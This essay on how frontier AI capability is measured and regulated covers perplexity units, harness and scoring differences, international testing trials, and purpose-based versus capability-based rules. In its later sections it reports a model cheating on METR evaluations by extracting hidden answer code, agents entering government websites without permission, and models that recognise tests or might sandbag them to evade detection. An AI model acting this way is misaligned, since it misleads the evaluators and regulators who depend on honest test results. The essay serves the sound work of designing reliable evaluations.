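Two developers might test their models on the same file of one million bytes (a byte is about one character of English). Developer A's tokeniser averages 4 bytes per token, so its model makes 250,000 predictions. At a log-perplexity of 0.80, its total error is 200,000. Developer B's tokeniser averages 5 bytes per token, so its model makes 200,000 predictions. At a log-perplexity of 1.00, its total error is also 200,000. Both models have an error of 0.20 per byte and have predicted the file equally well, but a lower limit of 0.90 per token would have stopped A and let B continue. B could be slightly better than A and still appear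 well inside the limit.

Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes this difference. The usual unit is bits per byte, which uses logarithms to base 2, and both models in the example would score 0.29. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested that developers might need to switch to it, IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议* reported on 23 November. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* had already used it to compare base models. Suleyman also gave the first direct comparison with OpenAI. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two results are comparable because the companies use the same tokeniser, and Suleyman called the access to OpenAI's text a special case.

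Tokenisers may also distort comparisons between one company's own models. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the new tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o. If the newer tokens were 5% longer, a score of 0.91 on them would equal about 0.87 on the old ones, a sizeable difference given that OpenAI's scores have fallen by only about 0.23 since GPT-3.5. Without a correction, the newer models would look worse than they are. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but allows that it is possible, since OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.

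Measuring models in bits per byte still requires choosing a text for them to predict. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own code. Pachocki left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given what OpenAI had trained them on, their ability to predict code is a poor measure of their general ability. The same objection applies to any current model whose developer has concentrated on something other than code.

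Magic's measurements show how much the text matters. The first three columns of results below are in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column is the share of competition mathematics problems each model solved after further training.

| Model | Operations in initial training | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning | Competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
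| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.67 × 10²⁴ | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 | 65% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.60 × 10²⁴ | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 | 27% |
| Magic V5, smaller run | 1.58 × 10²³ | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 | 31% |
| Magic V5, largest run | 1.63 × 10²⁴ | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 | 72% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra are almost equal on code and research papers, but Nemotron is clearly ahead on mathematical reasoning. A limit on code would therefore affect both models alike, while a limit of 0.65 on mathematical reasoning would stop Nemotron but not DeepSeek.

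A common test would therefore need several kinds of text that no competitor owns, and the text would have to stay secret because a model trained on it would predict it too well. Magic removed from its tests any document that shared a run of 96 characters with its training data. It could do this only for its own models, because it had no access to other developers' training data. An outside assessor would have the same problem unless developers let it inspect their training data.

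### Low scores and wrong answers

The table also shows that a model with better perplexity can be less able to solve problems. Nemotron predicts mathematical reasoning better than DeepSeek V4 Pro but solves less than half as many competition problems. Magic suggests that Nvidia's later training was weaker. The comparison isn't entirely even, since the developers presumably put very different amounts of computation into that later training, but a regulator ranking the finished models by perplexity would still have put them in the wrong order.

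A more basic objection from Google DeepMind researchers is that a good score does not show that a model is right. PYMNTS reports it alongside Pachocki's proposal, although it probably comes from work that appeared ten months earlier. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied a model that has to copy a string of zeros and ones. If it can confidently copy a very long row of zeros, it will tend to write all zeros even when the last digit is a one. The copy is wrong, but the model has made only one bad prediction among thousands of good ones, so its log-perplexity is close to zero. The researchers proved that, for a wide class of transformers, the design behind most language models, any model that copies some string confidently at any length must have such failures. They saw the same pattern in a small model they trained and, less cleanly,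 in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

Perplexity can also give the more accurate of two models a worse score. In a simplified case, a model chooses between two answers with accuracy a and constant confidence c, so its log-perplexity is −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c). A model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident scores 0.50. One that is right 85% of the time but 99% confident scores 0.70. The second score is higher, and therefore worse, because confident mistakes add heavily to log-perplexity.

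Veličković and colleagues tested whether perplexity tracks accuracy by training a model to say whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, saving a copy every 100 steps. On strings of the length used in training, copies with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between perplexity and accuracy. On strings eight times longer than the longest in training, the correlation was positive, so copies with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

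These results come from artificial tasks and mostly small models, and they don't refute the broad trend in OpenAI's figures, where prediction and ability have improved together. They matter more for a limit than for a trend, because a limit has to classify each model correctly. They also suggest that a developer could cheat by making a model overconfident, which would worsen its score without changing its first choice of answer. An assessor could correct for this with full access to the model, but not with only the developer's reported score.

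### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

OpenAI's models offer a simple test of whether perplexity measures capability. thezvi reads the company's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. But GPT-4 scores 125.8 on Epoch's index and GPT-5.2 scores 153.8. By the rough rule that the length of tasks a model can complete doubles with every five points, GPT-5.2 could complete tasks nearly fifty times as long. However, Epoch offered that rule as a description of models at the index's launch, and it may not hold over a range as wide as 28 points.

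Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before they answer. A perplexity limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed the company to develop everything up to GPT-5.2. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so the same limit would probably have restricted development in 2026, but it would not have captured most of the progress in the preceding three years.

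Pachocki could argue that perplexity correctly measured GPT-4's potential. If pretraining creates abilities and later training draws them out, GPT-4 may already have contained much of what GPT-5.2 could do. That potential matters a good deal for safety, because someone may find out how to use it after the model's release. OpenAI could test the idea by giving GPT-4's base model the later training it gave GPT-5.2. If the result came close to GPT-5.2, the two models' similar perplexity scores would reflect similar potential, which would have been important to know in 2023. If it fell far short, perplexity would not be measuring abilities that later training creates.

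A standard could use both perplexity and a benchmark index, because perplexity doesn't measure what a finished system can do now, while the index can't be used to predict what a half-trained one may become. Stricter requirements could then apply to any model that crossed the threshold on either measure. Pachocki's reference to "other measurements" is compatible with this approach.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks perplexity is a natural measure to track and limit under many possible schemes for pacing AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes her on his blog thezvi, accepts that perplexity leaves out at least half of what matters but wants every leading laboratory to publish its scores anyway. He doesn't mind if different laboratories' scores aren't comparable at first, because changes between one company's successive models are already informative. He doubts that Anthropic can publish soon,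 since it has just sold shares to the public and is in a legally sensitive quiet period until 14 December.

A regulator could even use such figures to set a limit without a common scale, by allowing each developer to improve its own score by no more than a set amount. But the leading company would keep its lead, so the others would have little reason to agree.

### General and specialised systems

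All three measures work best on models of the same kind. A chess program doesn't predict text, so it has no log-perplexity on OpenAI's code. It has no Epoch score either, because Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90%. Computation can put a chess program and a chatbot on one scale only because it doesn't measure what each learned.

Epoch AI warns that a specialised model that does take the tests may get a low score on the index even if it is very capable in its own field. For example, if a model scored 90% on ARC-AGI and 10% on WeirdML, Epoch's formula would imply a capability of about 156 from the first result alone and about 118 from the second. The index gives each model a single number, and a number between these two would not describe its performance on either test.

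Two models are easy to compare if one is at least as good as the other at everything, because it will rank first on any sensible average. If each is better at something, the ranking depends on how the subjects are weighted. For example, a general model might score 60 in chemistry, 90 in programming and 85 in law, while a specialised one scores 95, 5 and 0. With equal weights, the general model averages 78 and the specialised one 33. If chemistry counts for 90% and the other subjects for 5% each, the general model scores 63 and the specialised one 86. The correct weights depend on which harms the standard is meant to prevent, so a regulator can't determine them by collecting more data.

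So one number can roughly rank general-purpose language models, but assessors can't use it to tell whether a general model is more dangerous than a specialised one. The standard could instead have a separate scale for each dangerous ability, with its own threshold. The specialised model above would then face strict rules for chemistry and none for programming. This needs tests that both kinds of system can take. A model that reads protein sequences cannot answer an exam question in English, so assessors would have to compare it with a general model on results, such as how many working designs each helps a scientist produce.

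## Would the same test give the same answer everywhere?

Even with a separate scale for each dangerous ability, a threshold is useful only if different testers give the same model roughly the same score. A developer whose model fails needs to know that it would fail again if retested, and a government that accepts a foreign test result needs to know that its own testers would have reached the same verdict.

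Some variation is unavoidable because a language model picks its words partly at random. In the earlier example, the extra rules applied once a model broke into 60 of 100 networks. A model with a 58% chance of breaking into each network would reach 60 in about 38% of test runs. Averaging ten runs would cut that chance to about 10%. Differences in method are harder to deal with because they push the score in the same direction every time.

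### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, as a trial of international testing. One was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, yet their scores differed by more than five percentage points (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The institutes compared their code and traced the gap to the software that picked the final answer out of the model's text and the limit on how much the model could write. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

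The second test, SQuAD2.0, measures reading comprehension and includes questions that have no answer. Here the scores differed because of deliberate choices, not mistakes that could be corrected. The American institute spent time refining detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering, and the model scored 82.7. Singapore gave it basic instructions and four examples, and it scored 77.5. Britain gave it basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. If a law had set a threshold of 80, the model would have exceeded it only in the American institute's test.

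Llama was also an easy case because anyone can download it, so all three institutes could run the same model. Most frontier models are available only through a company's servers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the same network, now called NAAIMES, warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money.

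### One day, two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory and instructions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to the foundation's write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

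The Standard harness runs every developer's model under the same conditions, and each model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasoned before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
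|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of effort, but at maximum effort the gap is still 36 points. Effort has a large effect on scores with the Standard harness but almost none with the other. Even with the Standard harness, more effort doesn't reliably help, since Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little.

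OpenAI had argued against the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting off the oldest part, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company argued that tests should use the settings its customers use. This argument benefits OpenAI, but it is reasonable. ARC Prize replies that a shared harness allows a fair comparison between developers, and that a truly general AI should manage without special help. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

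A regulator who wants to rank models should probably side with ARC Prize. One who wants to know how much damage a model could do has more reason to use the best harness available, since an attacker would do the same. But someone may build a better harness a month after the model is approved, and the model could then cross the threshold without having changed.

Scores can also be reported without their test conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% appeared widely beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in The Next Web's own coverage, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which was used for Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%.

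### When a model cheats

The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

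METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but it also removed all the data from several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. The model would have been below a legal threshold of 50 hours under METR's usual rule and above it under either alternative.

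Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the test is meant to measure whether a model can do the work. But a model that extracts protected answers from a test environment has shown some of the skill that a hacking test measures. METR believes that the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so results could differ even under a shared scoring rule.

METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That judgment may well be right, but a different tester could have disagreed based on the same data.

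### Agents in nine languages

The network's second joint exercise compared how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it. The other participants were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

In the third exercise, the same members moved from testing conversations to testing agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe two sets of tests. Singapore ran the first, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each got 156 tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, some were innocent but had malicious instructions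 hidden in a file or web page, and some were innocent but easy to carry out unsafely. The other institutes checked results in the languages they knew.

One agent behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. Some of these differences are misleading. The second agent was 8 points safer in Farsi than in English at protecting sensitive information, but Canada's institute found that the agent often failed to operate the translated tools. The institute suspects the agent was less able to follow malicious instructions in Farsi, and expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it.

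The choice of judge also affected the results. Two other AI models graded the same transcripts as the human reviewers. One disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient, although both were stricter than the humans in Mandarin. A country that used AI judges could therefore report a different safety score from one that used human reviewers, even for the same transcripts.

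Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the second set of tests, on hacking. They gave two openly available models tasks from two benchmarks, 40 from Cybench and 79 from Intercode, with ten attempts at each task. Then they varied the instructions, the tools, the amount of text the model could use and its temperature, which controls how random its output is.

Most of these changes made little difference. When the testers removed a tool, the models usually managed without it, and doubling the text limit produced almost no extra successes. Temperature had a clear effect on only one of the two models, whose average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings. These results are more reassuring than those from ARC-AGI-3, but two models are a small sample. The testers also did not vary how much of its own reasoning a model can retain, which differs between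 ARC Prize's harnesses.

The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. With the standard instructions, the two models solved about 57% and 68% of the Intercode tasks but 8% and 11% of the Cybench ones. If two countries restricted any model that solved "half of a recognised set of hacking tasks", one could choose Intercode and restrict both models, while the other could choose Cybench and restrict neither.

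### Faulty and outdated questions

Even well-known benchmarks contain many errors. In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two widely used sets of programming problems, and found broken tasks in both. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics questions.

The third joint exercise shows how such faults affect a score. One hacking task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually called "encrypt.py", and 4 of 10 attempts failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Seah and colleagues note that a stronger model could probably have solved these tasks another way, so not every fault caused a failure.

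Most faults of this kind lower the score. In a test for dangerous abilities, a lower score helps the developer, because the model looks weaker than it is and may stay below the threshold.

A benchmark can also become too easy. With the Provider Adapter, all six of Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are between 96.7% and 99.9%, which leaves almost no room to measure a better model. A regulator who kept using such a test would still get consistent results, but would learn very little from them about which of two strong models was more dangerous.

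### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In the third joint exercise, one agent was told to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US social security number. It complied, but described the task as an exercise and advised the user to treat "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which the two agents seemed to detect that the setting was artificial.

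In that case the model may have looked more dangerous than it was, since it might have refused a request it thought was real. The opposite error is more worrying. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, it would pass and then misbehave after release. A model that deliberately did badly on a capability test would be placed in too low a tier. Because the error can go either way, testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to the score.

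NAAIMES advises testers to report anything a model writes that suggests it has recognised a test, and to discuss how this might affect the result. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure that. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and considers it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so visible. METR might worry more if a future model showed far less misbehaviour, because it could have learned to avoid detection.

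### One model, two verdicts

The effects of the harness, scoring and faulty questions can add up. For example, countries A and B might both require special approval for any model that breaks into at least 60% of the same 100 simulated networks, and both might test the same model.

Country A uses a basic harness. The model breaks into 50 networks fairly and another 8 by finding an access code that the testers left on the machine by mistake. Country A counts those 8 as failures, along with 4 networks that nobody could enter because a file is missing. The score is 50%, and the developer may release the model.

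Country B uses a harness with better memory, and the model breaks into 56 networks fairly. Country B also counts the 8 it entered with the access code, since a real attacker would use one too, and leaves out the 4 faulty networks. The score is 64 out of 96, or 67%, and the developer has to apply for approval.

Either country could defend its method. No single difference explains the result. Country A would get 56% if it changed only its harness, 58% if it changed only its rule on cheating, and 52% if it only removed the faulty networks. An official who checked the differences one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

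### Agreeing on a method

The obvious remedy is to write down the whole procedure, including the harness, the time limit, the scoring rule and the treatment of faulty questions. The institutes began doing this in July 2026 with their guide. They recommend that testers always score answers the same way, but allow them to adjust the instructions and settings when the aim is to find the most a model can do. Testers should then refine those settings on one set of questions and report the score from a separate set they have not looked at. Otherwise the instructions may suit those particular questions and make the score too high.

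The guide does not cover agents, which led to the disputes over ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute says the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next round of work.

For approval decisions, a standard could require two results, one from a fixed harness and one from a serious attempt to get the model's best performance. Officials could use the first to compare models and apply the threshold to the second. The second would vary more between countries because it would depend on the testers' skill and budget. If two institutes disagreed, it would usually make sense to trust the higher score, provided it was obtained fairly, since a model can't easily show an ability it doesn't have.

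On 20 April 2026, Singapore put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8 as an international standard for testing generative AI through benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind and says that it should make results easier to reproduce and compare. It builds on testing tools and guidance that Singapore already offers at home. Experts from more than 35 national bodies were due to discuss it that week, including some from China, which does not belong to the institutes' network.

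The project is at an early stage. *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems*, a note by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, lists it as ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8. "AWI" stands for "approved work item" and "TS" for "technical specification", a type of document that ISO uses for subjects still under development. The proposal covers only how to test, and it would have to be very specific to prevent differences like those on SQuAD2.0, where the three institutes followed the same broad strategy but got results more than nine points apart.

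### Replacing a test without moving the threshold

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors like the wrong file name. According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's institute proposes as a compromise that testers publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as questions on hacking or biological weapons.

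Secret test questions eventually become known, and models can become too capable for even a secret test, so a testing body has to replace its questions regularly. Hassabis suggested replacing them every quarter at first. But a law needs a stable threshold, because developers plan their models long before the tests those models will take exist. A score of 60 on the January test may represent a very different ability from a 60 on the April test.

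A testing body could keep the threshold steady by running some older models on both the old and new tests, much as Epoch AI links benchmarks for its index. If three models scored 50, 60 and 70 on the old test and 20, 30 and 42 on a harder new one, an old threshold of 60 would become 30. Developers already use older models as a reference for a similar purpose. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers check whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than one they previously judged safe enough to release.

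Each conversion adds some error, though. If the errors were independent and typically 3 points each, four conversions in a year would produce a typical total error of 6 points. The method also assumes that the new model resembles the older ones. If its strengths are very different, two tests that agree about the older models may disagree about the new one.

The law could describe the ability in words, such as breaking into a typical company network without human help, instead of setting a fixed score. The testing body would then publish the matching score for each new test. Developers would have less certainty, but the body could give them several months' notice of the score while keeping the questions secret. The body would also need lasting access to the older reference models. It can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but a company can withdraw a closed model at any time, so the standard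 would have to require developers to keep the reference models available.

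## Should a system's purpose change the standard it has to meet?

A hospital that buys software for sorting emergency patients needs to know how often it will give someone with a heart attack low priority. A score on a hacking test doesn't measure that, however carefully the testers agreed on the test setup. Regulators have traditionally based AI rules on a system's purpose, while most proposals for frontier models base them on the model's capabilities.

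### Rules by purpose

The same error rate does more harm in some uses than in others. A chess program that is wrong 2% of the time makes an occasional odd move, but in an emergency department with 200 patients a day, a triage program with the same error rate puts four of them in the wrong place in the queue. A purpose-based rule can allow that error rate in chess and require a much lower one in triage.

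Knowing a system's purpose also helps testers decide what to measure. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a system built for one task has an obvious target, a limited range of inputs, and results that other testers can reproduce. To test triage software, an assessor could take 10,000 past patients whose final diagnoses are on record and count how many the software would have ranked too low. A general model has no such target, so testers measure broad abilities such as reasoning, but it is hard to predict from those how well the model will do any particular job.

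Regulators face a similar difficulty when they write one rule for every use of a general model, because those uses carry different risks. A publisher of children's stories has to worry about what suits a six-year-old, a lawyer about invented facts and client confidentiality, and a programmer about security holes. One model may serve all three, but their uses share little beyond technical features, such as the computation used to train it. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules aimed at the model itself are often "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

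Companies can also avoid a rule that targets a specific technology by switching to another. European law on genetically modified crops targets one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations that can give crops the same commercially useful traits. According to Wang and colleagues, the resulting crops may be at least as risky as those the law covers.

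*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that regulators stop relying on benchmark scores and sort fields of use into two tiers. In high-risk fields, a person would have to stay involved because AI cannot safely work there alone. In low-risk fields, users would decide for themselves, helped by disclaimers and information.

### Rules by capability

Purpose-based rules work only if the declared purpose is a good guide to what the system will do. A general model's declared purpose often isn't, because users find their own uses for the model and agents may act without permission, as OpenAI's agents did when they got into government websites.

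A rule about use may also fail to hold the developer responsible for widespread harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under a purely use-based system, the police would respond to each fraud, but the company whose model made them possible might face no consequences. The paper also objects that many use-based rules require advance risk assessments from firms that only deploy AI, which spreads the burden across the economy. A capability rule for frontier models, by contrast, applies to a handful of developers.

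Punishment is also a poor remedy for irreversible harm. For this reason, even Wang and colleagues accept rules about technology as a last resort, if three conditions are met: rules about use are impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of regulating outweigh the harms. They suggest that engineered pandemics could justify such rules.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many risks meet those conditions. Hacking is harder to classify than a pandemic. Police can prosecute hackers and companies can restore their files from backups, but agents that attacked thousands of companies in one night could overwhelm both remedies.

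### How the EU AI Act uses both

The European Union's AI Act has rules for both AI systems and general-purpose models. It applies to companies that sell these systems or supply these models in the EU, wherever the companies are based, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The purpose-based part of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as employment, education and access to essential services. Providers of systems for these uses have to manage risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system, among other duties. The capability-based part covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". Developers of these higher-risk models have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model belongs to this group if it crosses the computation threshold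 or is officially designated, and a separate annex sets out the criteria for designation (EU-OSHA, 2024).

The two parts now follow different timetables. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety laws, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The National Law Review includes medical devices in the second group. The amendments did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, which already apply, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

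The preamble to the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Purpose-based rules need many such standards, since a test for triage software is no use for a hiring program.

Purpose-based rules also give providers some control over how their systems are classified. Under the amended Act, part of a product counts as a safety component if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. For example, software that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger would qualify, but software that schedules the doors' maintenance for efficiency would not, even if both used the same model and sensors. A provider may be tempted to describe a borderline feature as a convenience.

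A new European Union ban covers AI systems intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It also covers any system from which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has no reasonable safeguards against them. Providers may still develop the underlying ability to generate images. An international standard could apply the same criterion to other harms, so that providers could not escape it by declaring a harmless purpose.

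Purpose also determines what the Act leaves out. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces the exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* justifies the exemption partly by the EU treaty, which leaves national security to the member states. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. A program that searches camera footage for a suspect might be exempt in one investigation but count as law enforcement, which is on the high-risk list, in the next. A rule based only on capability would give no reason for such an exemption, since a military model can be as capable as a civilian one.

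### Four systems under three standards

The example below uses invented figures to show what each kind of rule misses. The network test is the one from earlier sections, and the protein test counts how many of a system's 100 designs work when a laboratory makes them. The three figures for the triage tool are those of the general model it runs on.

| System | Operations in training | Networks entered, out of 100 | Working proteins, out of 100 | Declared purpose |
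|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier agent | 5 × 10²⁶ | 85 | 65 | Office work |
| Open-weight model, some months behind | 6 × 10²⁵ | 64 | 40 | None in particular |
| Biological design model | 10²² | Cannot take the test | 80 | Designing enzymes |
| Hospital triage tool | 10²⁶ | 70 | 45 | Sorting emergency patients |

Under a capability-only standard, strict rules might apply to any system that enters 60 networks. They would rightly cover the frontier agent. They would also cover the open-weight model, whose developer can't monitor people who run their own copies or stop them from removing its refusals. To comply, the developer would have to keep the model closed, which is a heavy burden if similar models are already free to download. If the threshold later rose to 75 as the frontier advanced, the open-weight model would become exempt.

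The biological model falls outside the standard because the test can't be run on it. The triage tool is covered, but the standard asks too much of its vendor, who has to show that nobody can use the tool for hacking even though nurses can only fill in a form about symptoms. The tool's main danger is that it could sort patients incorrectly, and no one checks for that.

A standard based only on purpose works well for the hospital's triage tool if triage is on its list of high-risk uses. The vendor tests the tool on past patients and makes sure a nurse can overrule it. But the standard does not cover the frontier agent, because office work is not a high-risk use, or the open-weight model, because it has no particular purpose. It covers the biological model only if biological design is on the list. In that case, the rules also apply to every program that designs enzymes for washing powder, but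 still not to the frontier agent, even though it designs working proteins 65% of the time.

A combined standard could cover any model that scores 60 on either test and any system with a listed use, which would include all four systems. The developer of the general model would be responsible for hacking risks, and the triage vendor for risks to patients. A customer that used the frontier agent to rank job applicants would take on the duties for employment uses. However, this standard could still overburden two of the developers. The open-weight developer would have monitoring duties it can't perform, and the biological model's developer might be a ten-person university group that would have to follow rules meant for a company with thousands of staff.

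The EU's version of a combined standard, the AI Act, would probably not cover the biological model. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one with "significant generality" that can do a wide range of tasks, and its high-risk list does not include designing enzymes. It also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. The other three systems all run on models above the Act's computation threshold, and triage is also a regulated use.

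### Specialised biological models

Recent work suggests that biological models cannot be judged by capability or purpose alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) assigns risk tiers by how useful a model's abilities are for misuse, how accessible the model is, and how serious the consequences could be. It puts protein design in a moderate tier but treats it as a leading concern when users also have the means to synthesize their designs. Genetic circuit design is also moderate, because it takes a lot of further work to become dangerous. Data analysis and the screening of compound libraries are low. The tiers are meant as a rough guide for policy, and nobody has validated them as a scoring system.

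On this view, the same design model could need stricter rules at a company that also runs an automated laboratory than at a university department that only publishes the designs.

The danger also depends on controls outside AI. Wang and colleagues describe a "risk chain" in which a malicious person needs materials, equipment and expertise as well as a design. Governments can screen orders for dangerous biological material and license the researchers who handle it, which limits what someone can do with a design model. But these controls will weaken if AI helps people find methods that don't require the restricted materials.

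*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a review of British policy, sets out several options for governing the models themselves. Governments could identify the riskiest tools, require risk assessments, and limit unrestricted access to researchers with relevant expertise. They could start more gently, with voluntary guidelines written with industry and risk assessments drawn from published research. They could also prepare society for wide access to these tools. A standard that relied only on limiting access would be fragile when training is cheap, because another group could train a similar model.

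Regulators also have to decide whom a dangerous model would help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the wording of developers' thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold for biological and similar weapons concerns help for "low to medium resourced actors". A specialised design model may be of great use to an expert but of little use to such people, who wouldn't know what to do with its output. A threshold written around them could therefore miss the model. Anthropic also has a higher threshold for help with novel weapons, which seems to suit specialised models better. But Anthropic acknowledges that "many models already" provide significant help of that kind if some of its wording is taken at face value.

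General models are now taking on some of the same work as specialised ones. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, compared with 82.6% for the company's Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A test like this could give regulators a common biological scale for both kinds of model. It would be harder to choose a test that measures dangerous ability without producing anything dangerous.

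### One model with two levels of safeguards

The triage tool showed that a product can need different rules from the model inside it. Anthropic's releases of 1 September 2026 are a clearer example. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, or trained parameters, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is on general release, with safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. At launch these were certain organisations in the United States, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). But all of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos to scan code for weaknesses.

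A standard could apply to an AI model, to each product built on it, or to each of the thousands of deployments in which customers use it for different purposes. If the standard covers only the model, a company gets no credit for restricting access. If it covers only products, a product such as Fable could pass even though a thief who stole the weights would get the model without Fable's safeguards.

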